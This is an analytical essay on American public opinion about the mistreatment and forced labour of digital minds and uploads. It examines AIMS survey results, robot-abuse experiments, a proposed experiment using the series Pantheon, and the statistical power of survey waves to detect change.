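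Uploads were only one of three examples in the definition, and most of the questions referred to "robots/AI", so respondents may have pictured robots. The statement that "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" is closer to the subject of labour abuse than anything in the uploading studies, though a person could agree with it without thinking about work. Participants could also donate part of a $2 bonus, and gave 29 cents on average. The best predictor of giving was a diet that restricted animal products, and the two most popular charities were for animals, so the donations are weak evidence of concern for machines.

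### What happens when people watch a machine suffer

Experiments avoid the self-selection problem. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes several in which Chinese participants read short pieces of fiction. Science fiction strengthened their identification with all humanity, apparently by inspiring awe, so a short text can change a broad moral attitude, at least briefly. This change might not benefit uploads. Laurie Lowell would say that they are part of humanity, but a reader who feels closer to the human race might as easily regard a copied mind as an outsider.

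In a more closely related laboratory study of robot abuse in Germany, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) showed 41 people two videos of Pleo, a small toy dinosaur robot. A person treated it kindly in one and tortured it in the other. Participants were more physiologically aroused during the torture video, and afterwards they reported feeling worse and having some concern for the robot. Playing with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference. But the researchers measured immediate reactions, and pitying a toy in a video is very different from believing it has rights.

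Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), a study cited by Laakasuo and colleagues, found that watching somebody victimise a robot, a patient in a vegetative state or a dead person led people to attribute more of a mind to the victim. Seeing Brandon Wan panic during his interrogation may likewise be part of what makes him seem like a person, so viewers may not have to decide that he is one before they object to how he is treated.

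*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,163 people read descriptions of AIs that varied in eleven ways and judged how wrong it would be to harm them. All eleven features made harm seem worse. A human-like body and signs of good social behaviour, such as expressing emotion and cooperating, had the largest effects. Chanda has both in *Pantheon*, which draws him with his own face and shows him worrying about his mother. A real upload that checked insurance claims for a company might appear to its employer only as a list of finished claims. Viewers who pity Chanda might therefore feel much less for such an upload, even if it were in his position.

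*Detroit: Become Human*, a 2018 game from the French studio Quantic Dream, deals even more directly with labour. The player controls androids who serve as domestic workers and assistants, and who may rebel. Karla Arrambide and colleagues (2022) studied people playing it and concluded that players bring their real-life moral intuitions to their decisions in the game. This doesn't rule out the game also influencing those intuitions, but a player who spares an android has not necessarily learned to do so from the game.

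### An experiment on Chanda's loop

None of these studies combines a story about forced uploads with random assignment and a delay before the questions. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning volunteers to watch either the third episode of *Pantheon* or something else, then questioning everyone several weeks later.

The meaning of the result would depend on what the control group watched. If it watched an unrelated comedy, a difference might only mean that *Pantheon* had reminded people how much they dislike bad employers. A drama about a human worker whose boss cheats him would be a better control, because both groups would see exploitation but only one would see an upload. Brewer and Cuddy suggest comparing benign with menacing portrayals, so a third group could watch "San Junipero". This would test whether any story about uploads raises concern, or only one with a victim.

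The questionnaire should ask about work and torture separately. One question could describe the insurance claims checker's thousand shifts and ask whether her employer is doing anything wrong. Another could ask whether an interrogator may restart a frightened copy. A third could ask about support for uploading, which would let researchers check whether approval of uploading and concern for uploads are correlated. Some wording could come from the AIMS survey. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes its first wave. The questionnaire should appear to come from a different research team, so that participants don't guess what the episode was for, and the researchers should tell them the truth afterwards.

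Such an effect would probably be small, so the groups need to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or about 390, people. On Brewer and Cuddy's support scale, that difference is roughly a quarter of a point. It would put the average viewer of the episode above 58 per cent of the control group.

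If a quarter of the participants didn't return for the second survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 520 people per group, or 1,040 for two groups. At the rate Pauketat and Anthis paid, about $18 an hour, an hour of everyone's time would cost a little under $19,000, plus the cost of the follow-up survey. Measuring attitudes beforehand would make the experiment cheaper. If people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, about 200 people per group would give the same chance of detecting the effect. But early questions about uploads might alert people to the theme, so the researchers would have to hide them in a longer survey some weeks before.

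Finding no difference would be informative but not conclusive. With 390 people in each group, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations either way, so a very small effect could still exist. One episode may also have less effect than a whole season. Participants paid to watch *Pantheon* also differ from people who choose to watch it, who might be more absorbed in it or already agree with it.

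*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) makes a general case for behavioural experiments on technologies that don't yet exist, because new technologies change what people consider acceptable. It gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which changed attitudes to sex before marriage. People in such experiments may not be able to predict how they would behave with a machine they have never used. This matters less for Chanda's loop, because the aim would be to find out how a story affects people's opinions now, while uploads exist only in stories.

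## Public opinion on the torture and forced labour of digital minds

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, questioned 1,232 American adults for its AIMS survey in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in spring 2023. In a supplement that summer, it asked another 1,099 about AI risk, chatbots and uploading. Anthis and colleagues analysed the answers of all 3,500 in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024).

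The researchers matched each sample to the US population on age, sex, region, race, education and income, and weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalance. Their definition of "robots/AIs", like the one in Pauketat and Anthis's smaller survey, included virtual copies of human brains, so nearly every question covers uploads, although few respondents can have had one in mind. "Sentient" meant able to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. Most of the moral questions in the main survey concern sentient AIs, so respondents could answer them without deciding whether a machine can feel, which Ellen Kim has to decide in *Pantheon*.

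For most statements, people chose one of six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion". The percentages below are the share of people with an opinion who agreed at least somewhat.

### Torture, exploitation and work

In 2023, 47.9 per cent of survey respondents supported a global ban on using sentient AIs for labour without their consent, and 55.8 per cent supported campaigns against exploiting them. About 76 per cent of respondents to the main survey thought it wrong to torture a sentient AI. In the supplement, which left out the word "sentient", 60.7 per cent agreed that torturing robots and AIs is wrong, 15.7 points fewer than in the main survey.

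The AIMS questionnaire measures moral disapproval of torture but support for a global ban on forced labour, so its results can't show whether Americans object much more to torture. Agreeing that torture is wrong doesn't commit anyone to action, while governments would have to negotiate and enforce a ban. Many people who think lying is wrong would vote against a worldwide ban on it. A fair comparison needs either a moral statement about forced labour or a proposal to ban torture, and the questionnaire has neither.

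Comparing the labour ban with other policies is fairer. The same people answered the question about campaigns, and the eight-point gap is too wide to be chance. But "exploitation" already implies wrongdoing, and supporting a campaign is easier than supporting a ban. The labour ban was also less popular than a ban on developing sentient AI, which 62 per cent supported that year. Pauketat and colleagues found the same order in 2021, and suggested that people may not think an AI can give or withhold consent. Anyone who thinks that would read the question as a proposal to stop robots from working.

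On average, about 18 per cent of respondents had no opinion on the questions in this group in 2021. If the same share had no opinion on the labour ban in 2023, roughly 39 per cent of all adults supported it and 43 per cent opposed it.

Other answers suggest that people condemn cruelty to AIs more readily than they object to AIs working for us. In 2021, according to Pauketat and colleagues, 81.6 per cent agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them, and 67.8 per cent thought it wrong to damage one physically without its consent. Yet 80.1 per cent also agreed that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans, a statement the researchers based on the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's treatise on robots as slaves. This statement doesn't mention sentience, so some people who agreed with it may have been thinking of machines that feel nothing. Others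 may hold both views, as many people do about farm animals and horses. In their view, Alliance would have wronged Vinod Chanda by frightening him but not by making him work.

Respondents also predicted how far people would exploit AIs in a future with many sentient ones. In 2021, the average answer was 3.26 for exploiting their labour and 3.40 for using them in research. Many Americans could therefore imagine digital minds as exploited workers ten months before *Pantheon* began. It is less clear that they objected, since only 30.3 per cent thought the welfare of AIs was among the most important social issues of the day.

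Some respondents may have agreed out of politeness. Pauketat and colleagues warned that people tend to agree with survey statements, and that words such as "torture" encourage socially acceptable answers. Respondents also showed little willingness to join a demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. But four in five endorsed AI subservience, which they would probably not have done if they had all been trying to sound kind.

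### Concern for copied brains

AIMS respondents also rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for eleven kinds of AI, on a scale up to 5. In 2021 "exact digital copies of human brains" ranked first, with 3.33, and AI video game characters ranked last, with 2.46. Both held the same positions in 2023, when the copied brains scored 3.43.

Respondents showed much less concern for an exact copy of an animal than for a copy of a human being. In the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between concern for copied animals and concern for human-like shop robots or AI personal assistants. So respondents probably care about a copied human brain because the original was human, and not simply because it is an exact copy of something that could feel. Viewers of *Upload* may care about Nathan for the same reason.

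The researchers also showed respondents pairs of circles and asked which pair best represented how connected each kind of AI was to humans. The 2023 sample rated copied brains about as connected to humans as "complex language algorithms", the kind of program behind ChatGPT. People may have understood the question in different ways, since a chatbot that millions talk to every day is connected to humans in a sense that an isolated upload is not.

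People can be concerned for uploads without wanting them to exist. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a report on the supplement, describes general opposition to uploading. One of its two questions gave arguments for and against uploading before asking people to place themselves on a scale. The arguments in favour were that uploaded people might live longer, use fewer resources and become more intelligent, and the arguments against were that they might stop being truly human and neglect the real world. The question left out who would own the computer and whether the uploaded person could leave it.

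No AIMS question is specifically about the forced labour of uploads. The question about copied brains doesn't mention work, and the one about forced labour covers robots, programs and brain copies together. Public opinion on the subject therefore has to be inferred from answers to the broader question, and support for the labour ban might well be higher if it applied only to copied people.

### What changed after 2021

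Anthis and colleagues found no statistically significant change in support for the labour ban between 2021 and 2023, and support moved little on several other questions. Average concern across the eleven kinds of AI did rise significantly, as did belief that existing AIs have something like a mind.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37.2% | 38% |
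| Ban on developing sentience in AIs | 57.7% | 62% |
| Concern for copies of human brains (out of 5) | 3.33 | 3.43 |

Pauketat and colleagues were more cautious about the same two waves in their 2023 report. They compared 93 answers and averages and corrected for the number of comparisons, because about five would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if nothing had changed. Nine differences were still significant after the correction. People felt more threatened by AI, thought current AIs better at analytical thinking, had read and watched more about AI, and thought AI more likely to become sentient within a century. Concern rose significantly for only one of the eleven kinds of AI, companion robots that resemble animals.

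Support for practical protection, such as welfare standards for sentient AIs, fell slightly. The drop was not statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that Americans were becoming more willing to protect digital minds. Average concern for particular AIs rose over the same period. Pauketat and colleagues compared this combination to the way people acknowledge that farmed animals suffer but give them little legal protection.

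The next wave surveyed 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that support for banning sentient AI had reached 66 per cent. This was about eight points higher than in 2021, a rise too large for sampling error to explain. The average concern score was 2.94 out of 5, and 17 per cent believed that sentient AIs already existed.

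Most people who supported the ban probably had reasons other than sparing digital minds from mistreatment, though that may have motivated some. In 2021 Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between moral consideration for sentient AI and caution about it, which includes support for this ban. In the 2023 supplement, people who were more cautious or felt more threatened tended to show less concern for how others treat AIs.

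The 2024 report is mainly about how the results differed between two samples. Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, using its option for a representative sample. Only 57 per cent of this group supported the ban, compared with 66 per cent of the main sample, and their average concern was 2.51, compared with 2.94. The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the questions. Age, sex, income, politics, experience of AI and the other factors in the researchers' model accounted for only 4.3 per cent of the gap in concern.

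The choice of panel changed support for the ban by nine points, about twice the change between 2021 and 2023. An apparent rise in concern for digital minds across polls from different sources could therefore easily come from a change of panel. The other questions in a survey may also affect answers. Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a short summary of the first waves, reports 69 per cent support for the ban in 2023, seven points higher than the main survey. The higher figure presumably comes from the supplement, which also asked people about human extinction.

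The Sentience Institute ran another survey wave and a supplement in 2025, according to Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026). That wave could be more useful than the 2024 wave for studying *Pantheon*. Netflix released the first season around the time of the 2024 wave, so few of the 2024 respondents can have finished it before they answered.

### The smallest change two waves could reveal

A flat result means little if the survey couldn't have detected the change in question. When about half of people support a policy, the standard error of the difference between two independent samples is

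√(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who answered. With 1,232 and 1,169 people, this comes to 2.04 percentage points. A difference is significant at the usual level if it is at least 1.96 times as large, which here means 4.0 points.

The threshold for a significant change is higher for the labour ban. Weighting reduced the samples' precision to that of simple random samples of 942 and 1,109 people, which raises the threshold to 4.3 points. Leaving out the 18 per cent with no opinion cuts these effective sample sizes to about 770 and 906 and raises the threshold to 4.8 points. A real change of 4.8 points would be significant only about half the time. Only a change of about 6.9 points or more would have at least an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

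If 2 per cent of adults watched a series, a high estimate for most of the works discussed here, and it raised their support for the labour ban by 20 points, national support would rise by 0.4 points (0.02 × 20). The Sentience Institute would need about 245,000 people with an opinion in each survey wave to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise.

If a series moved each viewer by 20 points, about a quarter of American adults would have to watch it for the national change to reach 4.8 points, and about a third for it to reach 6.9. If only 2 per cent watched, national support could rise by at most 2 points, even if every viewer switched from opposing to supporting. The flat result on labour is therefore compatible with the series having persuaded anywhere from none to all of its viewers.

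The survey still detected a rise in average concern for the eleven kinds of AI. An average of many answers is less noisy than one answer, so it can reveal changes as small as about 0.09 standard deviations. If 2 per cent of adults had each become more concerned by a full standard deviation, a very large shift, the national average would have risen by only 0.02. A series with an audience that size therefore couldn't have produced the whole rise. The cause must have reached many more people, unless the rise was partly a difference between the two samples.

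Asking respondents whether they had seen the series would be of limited help. Two per cent of the 2023 sample is 23 people, and an estimate of support among them would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. AIMS also interviews new people in each wave, so there is no record of what those 23 thought before they watched it. The closest AIMS comes to counting viewers of such scenes is a tick-list of experiences, on which 13 per cent said in 2024 that they had seen somebody abuse a robot in a gif or other visual media. That would include internet clips of engineers kicking robots. If seeing such abuse had raised support by 20 points among all of them, the national figure would have risen by 2.6 points, still below the threshold.

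### LaMDA, ChatGPT and companion chatbots

Several events between the first two waves reached a far larger public than *Pantheon* did. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* credits the affair with alerting the public that they might soon live with sentient AIs, although most scientists and philosophers would not agree that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine also wrote that LaMDA wanted Google to regard it as an employee, not as property, and to ask its consent before experimenting on it. The AIMS survey includes questions about banning labour without consent and about medical experiments without consent, so his story was as relevant to both as any of the fiction, and people encountered it as news. If support for the labour ban had jumped by 2023, Lemoine's story would have been a more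 obvious explanation than Chanda's.

The release of ChatGPT that November may help explain the rise in belief that current AIs can think analytically, since millions of people had just watched a program write essays. It explains a change in sympathy less well. In 2023, 20 per cent thought some AIs were already sentient and 10 per cent thought ChatGPT was, but Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis judged belief in existing sentient AIs to be about the same as in 2021. When they asked about fourteen abilities of language models, people's ratings for friendliness correlated more strongly with their ratings for rational thought than with their ratings for feelings. A chatbot can thus seem more intelligent and friendlier without seeming any more able to suffer, and people who saw it that way would have little reason to object to making it work.

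News about AI also brought warnings of extinction and uncontrollable machines. People who feel threatened by AI tend to show less concern for it, so this coverage could have lowered support for protecting digital minds while something else, possibly fiction, raised it. The flat result on labour might then reflect two opposite effects cancelling out. Pauketat and colleagues point out that their evidence linking threat to lower concern is only correlational, so it is not a reliable basis for defending the claim about fiction.

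The best AIMS evidence that fiction shapes opinion comes from 2021. People who reported more exposure to stories and information about AI scored differently on five of six measures of moral consideration and gave different answers to seven of nine questions about the future. They generally showed more concern, whereas people who owned a robot or AI device did not differ significantly from those who didn't. Pauketat and colleagues took this as a sign that narratives and messages may shape opinion more than devices do, but noted that it doesn't establish cause.

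Their measure of exposure has the same weakness as Pauketat and Anthis's, since it counts news and interactions with AI devices as well as fiction. Exposure rose significantly between 2021 and 2023 while support for protective policies drifted downwards. The extra exposure probably came mostly from news about chatbots and their dangers, which may explain why it didn't make people more protective.

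Companion chatbots are a more likely influence on the later waves. Pauketat describes research that treats heavy users' attachments to ChatGPT and Replika, an AI companion app, as a new kind of relationship. Someone who talks to a companion every evening might come to care about it without being influenced by television. They might also worry less about whether it gets paid than about losing it, since the company can alter or delete it.

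Even in late 2024, only 29 per cent of the main AIMS sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48 per cent had had none of the listed experiences. In the Prolific sample, 64 per cent had talked to one, and concern was lower on average. The two samples differ in too many ways to attribute the lower concern to these conversations. Within the samples, people with more exposure to AI tended to be more concerned, which makes the lower Prolific average even harder to explain.

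Each of these causes should affect different survey answers. Stories about uploaded workers should raise concern for copied brains more than for shop robots, and support for the labour ban more than general unease about AI. ChatGPT should mainly change what people think language models can do, while companion chatbots should raise concern for AI assistants and companions. Between 2021 and 2023, belief in AI's analytical ability rose, which is consistent with ChatGPT's influence. Concern for copied brains rose by a tenth of a point, which was not significant in the stricter analysis, and support for the labour ban didn't change detectably. Concern rose significantly for only one of the eleven kinds of AI, animal-like companion robots, and none of these causes explains that well.
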